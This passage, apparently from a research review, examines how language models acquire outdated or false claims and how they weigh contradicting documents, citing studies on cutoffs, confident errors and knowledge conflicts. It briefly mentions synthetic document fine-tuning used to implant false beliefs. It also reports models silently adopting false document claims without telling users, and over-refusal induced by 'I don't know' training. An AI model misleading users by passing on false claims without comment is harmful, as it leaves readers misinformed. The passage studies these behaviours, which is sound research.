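Evidence from patients shows that one factor can occur without the other, but does not show the reverse. Researchers can test for both cases in language models, because they can change one process, keep an unchanged copy of the model for comparison, and repeat the experiment as often as needed.

The researcher first collects false or outdated claims that the model gives from its weights alone, recording each answer and the model's confidence in it. The researcher then puts good evidence against each claim in the context and records which claims the model still makes. Next, the researcher makes two separate changes, each to a fresh copy of the model.

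| Change to the model | What to measure afterwards | Result if the processes are separate | Result if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one stored claim | Resistance to evidence on the other, unrelated claims | No change | Resistance changes on them too |
| Improve the evaluation of evidence | Answers given with no evidence in the context | No change, so the false answers remain | The answers shift |

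Both rows have to match the predictions in the third column. If only one does, the reason might just be that one change was weaker than the other.

The current date, though the most famous example, would be a poor choice for the claim to correct. Learning that the year is 2026 would give a model a reason to stop treating every document from 2026 as fiction, so its resistance would fall on many subjects even if its evaluation of evidence had not changed. A minor politician's birthplace would be safer. After improving evaluation, the researcher should also check the model's confidence as well as its answers. If the training lowered the model's confidence in everything it had stored, evidence would change its answers more easily, and the worked example shows that a change in priors alone can look like better weighing of evidence.

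The model's prior that evidence is forged should be tested separately because it affects every claim. One test is to present the same article sometimes as text pasted by a user and sometimes as a result of the model's own search. A model that weighs evidence well should respond more strongly to the search result, which is harder to fake. If a model resists both equally, something other than its prior for forgery is the problem.

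The evidence also has to be in the prompt. Otherwise, the experiment measures whether the model opened the page, as with most of the failures that Walters and colleagues recorded. The test also needs to pair true stored claims with false documents. Without such pairs, a model trained to agree with whatever it reads would pass both rows of the table, because it would show no resistance and its unaided answers would stay the same. Yet it would give up correct answers as readily as the 15 models in the climate study.

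Finally, researchers should measure the unaided answer in more than one form. Van Adrichem and colleagues also edited the weights of OLMo2-1B. When they edited the stated year, it reached the target in all eight trials, but the year implied by verb tense stayed between 2020 and 2023. When they edited the tenses instead, the implied year came within six years of every target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. This dissociation in both directions separates two stored versions of the same fact, not generation from evaluation. A researcher who had asked the model only for the year would have concluded from the first edit that the stored claim was corrected, and might have blamed the evaluator for any remaining outdated behaviour.

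## How a false or outdated claim gets into a model

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights so that the word that came next in a text becomes slightly more probable, without marking any sentence as true or false. A single mention of a fact usually has little effect, but hundreds of mentions in different wordings push the weights in the same direction until the model can give the fact in answer to new questions. In the same way, the model stores falsehoods that many web pages repeat and truths that later go out of date. Synthetic document fine-tuning, which researchers use to implant false claims, relies on the same process.

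A model that learned to predict perfectly would reproduce the proportions in its training text. Suppose 900 sentences name one person as head of a company and 100 name her successor. The model would give the old name a probability of 0.9, and if it always picks the most probable word, it would answer with the old name every time. If 60 of the 1,000 sentences mention 2026 and 55 of those name the successor, adding "in 2026" to the question would raise the successor's probability to 55/60, or about 0.92, so the same weights can produce either claim depending on the wording of the question.

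Real models follow such counts fairly closely, at least for the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often the phrase "In [year] there" came before a past, present or future verb in the training text of OLMo2, which is public. The text came in two stages, a large general collection from the web and then a smaller, curated one. The counts put the present at 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. The present implied by the verb tenses of the 1B model moved from 2021 to 2023, and that of the 7B model from 2022 to 2024. (The B stands for billions of weights.)

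The year these models state comes instead from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they gave scattered answers when asked for the current year in ten different wordings, and the answers averaged between 2011 and 2016. After the first round of fine-tuning on example conversations, they answered 2023 every time, which was the most frequent year in those conversations. A relatively small amount of text late in training can therefore determine what a model says while leaving a related claim from earlier training unchanged.

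### How a model recalls a fact

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each adding information to a list of numbers for every word. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) and Mor Geva and colleagues (2023) worked out roughly how a fact gets from the weights into an answer. They switched off parts of a network, or copied activity from one run into another, and checked whether the answer changed.

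When a model processes the prompt "The capital of Peru is", its early and middle layers build up a representation at the word "Peru" that includes what it has learned to associate with the country, such as its continent, language and capital. The information that the prompt is about a capital moves separately to the last word. In later layers, attention, a mechanism that moves information between words, extracts the capital from the representation of Peru and brings it to the last word, where the model predicts "Lima" as the next word.

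Van Adrichem and colleagues found that OLMo2-7B chooses verb tenses in a similar way, with the year as the subject and the tense as its attribute. Between layers 4 and 22, one direction in the model's activity at the last token of the year carried the information about tense. When they replaced its value with the one from a prompt about another year, the verb changed to match. They found no consistent pathway of this kind for the year the model states.

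Recall can fail at either step. The weights may not contain the attribute, or they may contain two conflicting attributes and the model may extract the wrong one.

### Why older facts outweigh newer ones

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for the second failure in four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They collected 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024, including heads of state, chief executives and sports coaches. For each model, they kept only the changes where it gave the newer name a reasonable probability when the question included a date. In 4.1 to 10.3 per cent of these, depending on the model, it favoured the older name when the question had no date. Adding a one-line date prefix restored the newer name in 61 to 81 per cent of those cases. Copying the activity of a single upper layer from the dated question into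 the undated one changed the answer in 72 to 85 per cent, which fits a failure of extraction.

Hossain and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because training text contains more about the older fact, but they did not count the text. Their results fit the hypothesis. In the three larger models, the conflict was most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. After an earlier change, mentions of the new office holder had years to accumulate. After a later one, there may have been too few mentions for the model to learn the new name at all.

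Vietnam's reduction of its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025 allowed a much larger test. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that had information about the reform. They then asked which province a given ward was in, without specifying a date. For wards whose old province had merged into one with a different name, 14 of those 20 models gave only the new province in at most 11 per cent of their answers. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised this to 100 per cent for six of the 20. The added words didn't mention the reform, so they could not have revealed the answer.

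Some of the old answers may be reasonable, because a question that mentions an abolished district could be asking about the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards by their new names, without the district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85 to 93 per cent of answers, so their earlier answers had followed the wording of the questions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82 per cent of the names that had also existed before the reform.

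Where the date appears in the prompt also matters. Phan and Nguyen put "today is" and the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. Ten of the 12 models tested without a reasoning trace still gave only the old province 68 to 100 per cent of the time. An "as of" date in the question worked better, and with reasoning it eliminated these answers in seven of eight models. Adding today's date to the system prompt may therefore leave many of a model's outdated answers unchanged.

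### Stated and effective cutoffs

Some developers give a knowledge cutoff as the date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable, but it does not show which period dominates the training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff to measure this for a particular source, such as Wikipedia. They collected a version of each of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, then measured each model's perplexity on these versions. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts a text, and the effective cutoff is the month with the lowest perplexity.

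The method gave March 2020 for Pythia, an open model, which is the date of the Wikipedia copy in its training data. RedPajamas was trained on a copy from March 2023 but best matched the 2019 versions of the articles. Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to two causes. New collections of web pages contain much old text, and deduplication software misses near-copies, so many old versions of an article can remain alongside the newest.

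Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated or reused estimates from Cheng's method for 13 models, and these were off from the end of the training data by an average of 2.71 years. Estimates based on verb tenses were off by an average of 0.85 years. But Cheng's method dates the version of a source that a model fits best, so its estimate may be correct for that source and still be several years away from the end of the training data.

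More recent models do not show the same lag behind their stated dates. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public in each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They plotted each model's accuracy by month and found the point where it levelled off after falling.

| Model | Release | Stated cutoff | Month when accuracy reaches the lower level | Approximate lag at release |
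|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | 1 month |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (October version) | 17 October 2026 | None found | June 2026 | 4 months |
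| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | None found | March 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | 8 months |

The two OpenAI models knew financial facts from two to four months after their stated cutoffs, while the Google and Anthropic models' knowledge matched their own stated cutoffs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) had already warned that knowledge can run a few months past a stated date. Li's questions test whether a model picked up a new fact, whereas Cheng's method tests which version of a whole article the model fits best, so Li's results do not prove that developers have solved the problem of old text. The Vietnamese results show that a model can pass a test like Li's and still answer from the older text.

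A model's knowledge of recent events also declines gradually before it ends. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and took eight months to reach the lower level. A model then becomes more out of date the longer it stays in use. When ChatGPT denied that Maduro had been captured, the version in use was about 16 months past its cutoff.

Models tend to place their own cutoffs too early. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the developer's date with the date each model gives when asked. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, but Anthropic's date was January 2025 and the benchmark detected a cutoff in December 2024. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021, although its stated cutoff was August 2023. One likely reason is that people go on writing about any given month for years, so the training data always covers the last months before a cutoff thinly. A model that underestimates its cutoff will also start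 with too low a probability that the present is a later year, which was the weak point in the worked example of the date.

### Errors made with high confidence

Age is only one source of false claims. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Hongshen Xu and colleagues studied wrong answers of all kinds. They called an error a delusion if the model's confidence in it was higher than its average confidence in its correct answers on the same set of questions. This definition doesn't require showing the model contrary evidence, so it identifies possible evidence-resistant false beliefs without establishing that they resist evidence.

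They measured confidence in several ways: the probability of the words in the answer, how often repeated attempts agreed, the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct, and a percentage the model stated. The table gives results for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Wrong answers (% of all) | High-confidence share of wrong answers: word probability | Agreement | "True" | Stated percentage |
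|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8 | 25.5 | 20.1 | 35.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 48.6 | 77.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | 31.7 | 17.1 | 42.5 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4 | 32.2 | 53.2 | 77.8 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.7 | 23.4 | 41.9 | 71.9 | 29.8 |

The share of wrong answers that count as confident depends more on the measure than on the model. For Mistral, it ranges from 17.1 to 91.8 per cent for the same set of wrong answers. The highest figure probably means that Mistral gives a high percentage for nearly everything, which makes the percentage useless for spotting errors. Larger models made fewer errors, but by most measures a greater share of those errors were confident. Averaging several measures did not resolve the differences between them. For Qwen2.5-72B, an average of three gave 33.9 per cent, well below the 71.9 per cent from "True" alone but above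 the 23.4 per cent from word probability alone.

Xu and colleagues then tested how firmly models kept to these answers, using six prompts that encouraged them with varying strength to say "I don't know". With the strictest prompt, Llama-3.1-8B withheld 40.3 per cent of its high-confidence errors and 69.7 per cent of its other errors. It also declined to answer 42.3 per cent of all questions, although only 28.8 per cent of its original answers were wrong, so it must have withheld many correct ones.

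Fine-tuning had a similar effect. The researchers replaced wrong answers in a training set with "I don't know" and varied the share of these examples. At 10 per cent, Llama refused 21.7 per cent of the questions it had earlier got wrong with high confidence and 43.9 per cent of the others it had got wrong. At 90 per cent, those figures rose to 96.2 and 99.1, but the model refused 93.4 per cent of all questions. The researchers also showed models their earlier answers and asked them to either revise each one or reply "I insist". They gave the second reply more often for high-confidence errors.

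Xu and colleagues selected answers the model was confident in, so it is unsurprising that those answers are harder to change. The tests also gave the model no new information when asking it to reconsider. It could draw only on the same weights, so its persistence is weak evidence of how it would respond to a document that showed it was wrong.

### How training produces confident errors

Xu and colleagues investigated where a model's confidence in false answers comes from by training one on questions about invented creatures, which it could not have seen before. They mixed in false answers and varied both their proportion and their consistency. The false answers to a question were all the same in the most consistent condition, while in the least consistent only a quarter were the same and the rest differed. As the proportion of false answers increased, high-confidence errors rose faster when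 those answers were more consistent.

The perfect predictor from earlier would behave in much the same way. If 8 of 20 training examples give the right answer and the other 12 all give the same wrong one, the wrong answer is most likely, with a probability of 0.6. If the 12 wrong answers all differ, each gets 0.05, and the right answer is most likely, with 0.4. A popular myth should therefore do more damage than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

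A false claim can evidently also arise in training when no text states it. Xu and colleagues found 206 high-confidence errors among 30,271 questions, although every training answer was correct. For each error, the training data contained on average 27 similar questions with the same answer the model wrongly gave. The model had apparently carried an answer over from one creature to another. When the researchers removed training examples that resembled the 206 cases or shared their answers, high-confidence errors fell from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent of all answers, and accuracy rose from 93.2 to 96.2 per cent. They did not report the effect of removing the same number of examples at random, so some of the gain could have another cause.

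### What retrieval and voting repaired

Retrieval gave the models something new to weigh. Xu and colleagues supplied 20 relevant passages with each TriviaQA question.

| Model | High-confidence errors (% of all answers), before and after | Other errors, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 → 2.6 | 21.5 → 6.9 | 69.3 → 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 → 2.7 | 31.6 → 9.7 | 59.9 → 87.6 |
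| Mistral-7B | 14.6 → 4.1 | 31.5 → 14.2 | 53.6 → 81.7 |

In Llama and Qwen, both kinds of error fell by about two thirds, and in Mistral the high-confidence errors fell further than the others. Evidence can therefore correct errors that tend to survive reflection. In two-factor terms, most of these errors look like faults of generation in models that could still evaluate well enough to use a passage. The remaining 2.6 per cent in Llama does not measure resistance to evidence, because some passages may have lacked the answer and others may have caused new mistakes.

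The other repair, which the paper calls a debate, was a vote. Three other models answered each question, and the researchers discarded the target model's answer unless enough of them agreed with it. No model revised its answer. When all three had to agree, Mistral's high-confidence errors fell from 14.6 to 1.3 per cent of answers, but its accuracy also fell, from 53.6 to 30.0 per cent, because the vote discarded more than two fifths of its correct answers.

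When an answer needed the agreement of only one other model, the vote removed 41 per cent of Llama's high-confidence errors and 64.5 per cent of its other errors. The three other models showed the same pattern. So models are more likely to share their confident errors than their hesitant ones. One would expect this if many of the confident errors come from falsehoods that recur across the web text on which all the models trained.

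The exact percentages may not hold for current models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 newer models and classed 44 per cent as expired, meaning the effect had largely disappeared.

### Ignorance and failed recall

A model's confidence in a wrong answer does not show whether it lacks the fact or has it and fails to produce it. In 2025, Adi Simhi and colleagues drew attention to confident errors about facts that a model can recall in other circumstances. Kim, Gal and colleagues propose a test to distinguish such errors from those where the model lacks the fact in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). They reworded each question that a model had answered wrongly, without adding hints, and also varied the instructions and the randomness of the output. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a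 semantic illusion. The name comes from a psychological experiment in which people say that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark, although they know it was Noah. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they called the error a confabulation, the clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62 per cent of errors were semantic illusions and 36 per cent were confabulations. In the remaining 2 per cent, the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. When Kim's group told the models they could answer "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4 per cent and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32 per cent, while semantic illusions stayed about the same. Most of the apparent confabulations had therefore occurred because the original prompt didn't offer that option.

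The test probably overstates how much the models know. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17 per cent of rewordings correctly and Llama 13 per cent. A model that guesses correctly one time in twenty has a 79 per cent chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts, which would be enough to count as knowing the answer. Refusals can make a model seem to know less than it does. In Li's financial test, GPT-6 Astra chose "I don't know" for 96.4 per cent of questions about 2026 when that option was available. When it had to choose one of four answers, it was right 53.8 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance.

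The two kinds of error respond differently to repair. Kim and colleagues found that when methods that look for signs of uncertainty flagged errors, 29.5 per cent of the semantic illusions were corrected, compared with 3.9 per cent of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20 per cent of confabulations. That is much lower than the rate Xu and colleagues achieved with retrieval, perhaps because these methods did not always supply the missing fact.

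Failed recall also complicates any test of how a model weighs evidence. Suppose a model places a Vietnamese ward in its old province, then reads an article dated 2026 and names the new province. The model may have accepted the article's claim, or the date may have prompted it to recall a newer claim it already held, as a bare date did for many of the models Phan and Nguyen tested. A researcher can check by giving the model an unrelated article with the same date. If the answer still changes, the improvement came from recall, and the model may be no better at evaluating evidence than before.

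## What models do when a document contradicts what they learned

If someone asks a language model whom the United States fought in the First World War, it will answer Germany. A researcher can then give it a passage stating that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917 and repeat the question to see whether the answer changes. Most research on knowledge conflicts uses some version of this experiment.

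Researchers often ask the first question in several wordings and drop it if the answers vary. Once the model has the document, its replies fall into three groups: the stored answer, the document's answer and anything else. Many papers summarise them with the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = stored answers / (stored answers + document's answers)

The ratio leaves out the third group, answers that match neither the stored answer nor the document's. A model that gives the stored answer 20 times in 100, the document's answer 20 times and something else 60 times has a ratio of 50 per cent, the same as a model that gives the stored answer 50 times and the document's answer 50 times.

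In most of these studies the document is false, which is convenient because researchers can take facts the model has right and generate thousands of contradictions automatically. But a model that keeps answering "Germany" is still correct. Testing for an evidence-resistant false belief requires a wrong stored answer and a true document. A model that readily accepts false documents will probably accept most true ones too, so a low rate of resistance is some evidence against such beliefs. A high rate is harder to interpret, because the model may have had good reason to reject the document.

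### Why the early results disagreed

The Taiwan example comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their software found the name, date or number that answered a question and replaced it throughout the passage with another of the same type. They tested versions of T5, a Google model, fine-tuned to answer questions from retrieved passages. A version trained on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, still gave the original answer up to 20 per cent of the time. A version trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, did so up to 75 per cent of the time.

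Much of this tendency to repeat learned answers came from fine-tuning. In one comparison, the memorization ratio was 29.5 per cent on questions from the training set and 1.5 per cent on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. The ratio was also higher when the training passages had been less relevant to their questions, perhaps because a model learns to ignore passages that often lack the answer.

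Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, gave models up to a hundred retrieved passages. In their best-performing settings, the models relied mostly on the passages. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, reports that less than 3.6 per cent of the answers in that study came from memory when the models had 50 to 100 passages. The models' confidence hardly changed when their sources contradicted one another, although it should have fallen.

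Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapped names were too easy to spot, because a passage that calls London the capital of the United States and then mentions the Washington Monument is incoherent. They instead had ChatGPT write a complete passage for each false answer, including one explaining that Néma, a town in Mauritania, was the capital of the Kingdom of France and home to its royal palace. Models that had often kept their answers when names were swapped mostly gave them up when shown these fluent passages. Given only two such passages as evidence, ChatGPT kept its stored answer 3.7 per cent of the time and GPT-4 8.9 per cent.

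The early studies therefore disagreed largely because they fabricated their documents in different ways. Xie and colleagues also found that larger models were more likely to keep their original answers when a document had been altered by swapping names, and suggested that these models were better at detecting incoherence. If so, some of what earlier work counted as over-reliance on memory was successful evaluation of the document.

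### True documents against wrong answers

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested models both when their own answer was right and the document's was wrong, and when the reverse was true. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, and showed models either the original source or a copy with the answer altered. The table covers the cases where only the model's own answer or only the document's was right. Figures are percentages, and the remaining replies gave a third answer.

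| Model | Only the document was right: followed it | Only the document was right: kept stored answer | Only the stored answer was right: kept it | Only the stored answer was right: followed document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1 | 4.2 | 58.5 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 5.1 | 43.6 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0 | 7.4 | 38.8 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 4.1 | 32.7 | 60.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1 | 5.7 | 23.7 | 62.6 |
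| Llama-3 | 79.3 | 4.1 | 20.8 | 52.9 |

These models, all from 2024 or earlier, seldom kept a wrong answer when given a true document. They gave up a right answer for a false document many times more often. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones almost twice as often. A study with only false documents would have wrongly suggested that Claude Opus was more resistant to correction. The two halves of the table are harder to compare because they contain different questions. A model is probably less sure of the answers it has wrong, and so gives them up more easily whether the document is true or false.

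In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) used only true documents. They asked three open models questions from six existing question sets without showing the source passages, then kept the cases where the model's answer was wrong and the passage contradicted it. When the models saw the passage, they repeated the wrong answer in 0.1 to 6.2 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the question set. Llama 2 gave the right answer 77 per cent of the time on average and a new wrong answer 21 per cent of the time, so it misread the passage far more often than it kept its original answer.

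These low rates may understate how often models stick to what they learned when a document contradicts it. The prompt told them to extract the answer from the passage, which left them little room to doubt it. Some of the stored answers were also little more than guesses. One question asked who the main performer was at "this year's halftime show", which nobody could answer without knowing the year. The model wrongly guessed Beyoncé.

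The main finding about the failures is that Llama 2 was more likely to keep a wrong answer when the passage mentioned it. In the same question, the passage said that Coldplay headlined the show and that Beyoncé was a guest. When Llama 2 kept a wrong answer, that answer appeared in the passage in 32 to 88 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 28 per cent across all the conflicts. To test whether the mention was a cause, Kortukov and colleagues added the wrong answer after the passage under the label "Unrelated text". On one set of questions, Llama 2 then kept it 12.0 per cent of the time instead of 0.4. Blanking out the wrong answer where it already appeared lowered the rate by at most 1.8 percentage points, and many of the affected replies became new errors. Poor reading therefore explains some of the failures. This matters for outdated claims because articles about a change usually mention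 what was replaced, and one about PayPal's new chief executive is likely to mention the old one.

Results from altered documents may also overstate how often models resist evidence in practice. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes DRUID, a dataset that pairs claims with evidence from real web pages. Augenstein's group found that conflicts with stored knowledge were rare in DRUID, and that artificial datasets exaggerated how often models reject what they read.

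### How current models respond

Jeripity Venkata argues that the literature mixes three situations. When a model reads one document and nothing has prompted it to state its stored claim, the quality of the document should matter most. When the stored claim and the document are both explicitly present, the result should depend on how well the model knows the fact. When the task specifies which source to use, that instruction should determine the result. The test used 450 PopQA questions, built from Wikidata and mostly about who directed or wrote a work or what genre it is. Each document was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film.

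The table shows how often models gave the false answer. In the middle columns, the model had answered the question in a turn before it saw the document. "Obscure" subjects are the third with the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "famous" subjects are the third with the most. The last column comes from a separate test with 100 of the questions.

| Model | Document alone (%) | After answering first, obscure (%) | After answering first, famous (%) | Told to use its own knowledge (%) |
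|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

Most of the models resisted the document more when they had already answered the question, especially on famous subjects. DeepSeek's figures exaggerate this effect, because a quarter of its replies gave neither answer. Quoting the model's earlier answer back to it in a single message had little effect on GPT-5.5, which still followed the document 98.2 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the model's own words must appear as an earlier turn for a real conflict to arise. However, only the two-turn prompt included the warning "New source disagrees", which might account for part of the difference.

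Gemini 3 had already told Karpathy that the year was 2024 when he showed it his articles, so their dispute had the two-turn form. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was the model least affected by its own earlier answers, so Gemini 3's commitment to its earlier answer probably doesn't explain the dispute by itself.

The instruction had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 and Claude almost always ignored the same false sentence. The claim they had learned was evidently still available while the document was in view, so giving the document's answer doesn't show that a model has accepted it. A passage followed by a question looks like a reading test, and a pupil can answer from the passage without believing it. The models' near-total agreement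 with the document in the first column may largely reflect how they interpret the task.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that the same contradiction can help or harm a model's performance, depending on the task. Telling models to ignore the passage and rely only on their own knowledge did not fully work. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2 per cent of the time when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 71.8 per cent when the passage made an implausible contrary claim, and 33.7 per cent when the contrary claim was plausible. What the model had learned also interfered when it was told to answer only from the passage. Its accuracy was then about 31 percentage points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with its knowledge.

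The tests behind GPT-5.5's 6.1 per cent and GPT-5.2's drop to 33.7 per cent used different evidence as well as different models. Jeripity Venkata used one unsupported sentence, usually with a randomly chosen name, and warned of errors. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from datasets where a question has more than one acceptable answer, so the passages gave real support to a different answer. They counted an answer as right if it matched what the model had said before. Some of GPT-5.2's wrong answers may therefore have been reasonable revisions, though its instructions were not to revise.

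### Adopting a false claim without mentioning the conflict

Counting answers does not show whether the model tells the user that something is wrong. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They started with 150 advanced multiple-choice questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept 86 that had a believable wrong option and that every model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. For each one, another model wrote a document arguing for the wrong option.

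On these questions, the five models together chose the document's answer more than half the time, although they had learned the right one. They did the same on an older set of conflicts, but mostly rejected the document's answer on a third set, whose documents were openly counterfactual. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often. Across all the sets, only about a third of the written justifications mentioned a conflict, and models were much more likely to keep the right answer when they mentioned one.

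Luo and colleagues call the most common failure silent adoption, in which the model adopts the false claim without mentioning the conflict. In flagged adoption, which was most visible in Gemini and Qwen, the model points out the conflict but still gives the document's answer. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek also noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. Evaluation in a model therefore seems to involve at least two steps, since a model can detect that a document conflicts with a stored claim without letting the conflict affect its answer.

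The group also put the documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the document's claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. An experiment that records only which answer a model picks would miss this difference. Either response protects the reader better than repeating the claim without comment.

A language model scored these replies, as in much of this research, and knowledge conflicts can affect the scorer too. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mark answers against a key. In one case, the key said that people can treat a toothache at home. The answer matched the key but also repeated the passage's advice to use motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human markers less than they agreed with one another.

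### What makes a model keep its answer

A model is more likely to keep an answer it gives with high probability. Wu and colleagues found that when this probability rose by 10 points, the chance of adopting the document's answer fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Sound evaluation would produce some effect like this, since better-supported beliefs should take more evidence to overturn. This finding therefore doesn't show that the strength of a stored claim and the weighing of evidence are the same process.

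A subject's popularity roughly indicates how often a fact about it occurred in training. In Jeripity Venkata's two-turn test, the odds that a model followed the document fell by 31 to 40 per cent with each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views, although the effect in Gemini was not robust. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in 2023. When Xie and colleagues gave it one passage supporting its stored answer and one contradicting it, it kept that answer about 80 per cent of the time for the most popular subjects.

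Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, got less regular results from 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. Their prompts stated a false capital for a country and then asked for its capital. In 17 of the models, the answer was more often the capital the model had learned if the country was well known, but this effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Those models may have trained on so much text that they know even obscure capitals well. Larger models generally kept their learned answers more often, but in some subjects the smaller models had not learned the answers in the first place. The smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any of the books even when nothing in the prompt contradicted what they had learned.

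Augenstein's group tested models on DynamicQA, a set of questions about permanent, changing and disputed facts. Altered passages moved models' answers more on permanent facts than on changing ones, the reverse of what one would expect. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary of that work, a fact's tendency to change had a correlation of −0.27 with the model being persuaded, compared with −0.10 for popularity and almost zero for the model's own uncertainty. So the claims most likely to be out of date may be among the hardest to correct through the context. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry. But most of those questions were about permanent facts, such as a film's director, where edits are a poor indication of whether the answer has changed.

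In nearly every study, plausibility affects whether models accept a document's claim. Wu and colleagues replaced Miami with Fort Lauderdale, with an invented city called Marisole, or with "Miameme". Models generally adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the truth. In Luo's realistic tasks, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents, whose errors users could most easily catch themselves, but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

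The balance of evidence also matters. Xie and colleagues varied the number of passages on each side, and GPT-4's memorization ratio on PopQA changed as follows.

| Passages for the stored answer | Passages against it | Memorization ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 65.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 75.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 91.0 |

Xie and colleagues call the preference for the stored answer confirmation bias. That label may be too harsh when the evidence is balanced. Two equally reliable, opposing passages cancel out, so a model that was fairly sure of its answer beforehand should keep it. This defense is weaker for GPT-4, which answered only about half of the PopQA questions correctly without documents.

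Some other effects can't be defended this way. Llama 2 kept 33.3 per cent of its answers when the supporting passage came first and 82.8 per cent when that passage came second. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage could make models rely on it as much as adding an explanation did, although repetition adds no evidence.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the question's wording could shift how often models gave their stored answers by up to 95 percentage points. In one Pythia model, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the probability of the false answer from 29 to 93 per cent, while similar filler lowered it in some Qwen and Ministral models. Fine-tuning after the main training made Qwen3 models keep fewer stored answers but made the instruction-following versions of Ministral keep more. A resistance rate measured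 with a single prompt therefore depends as much on that prompt as on the model.

### When resistance is justified

A simple calculation shows when a model should side with its memory. Let p be the probability that the stored answer is right and d the probability that the document is right. Suppose that their errors are independent and that exactly one of them is right. Then

P(stored answer is right) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + d(1 − p)]

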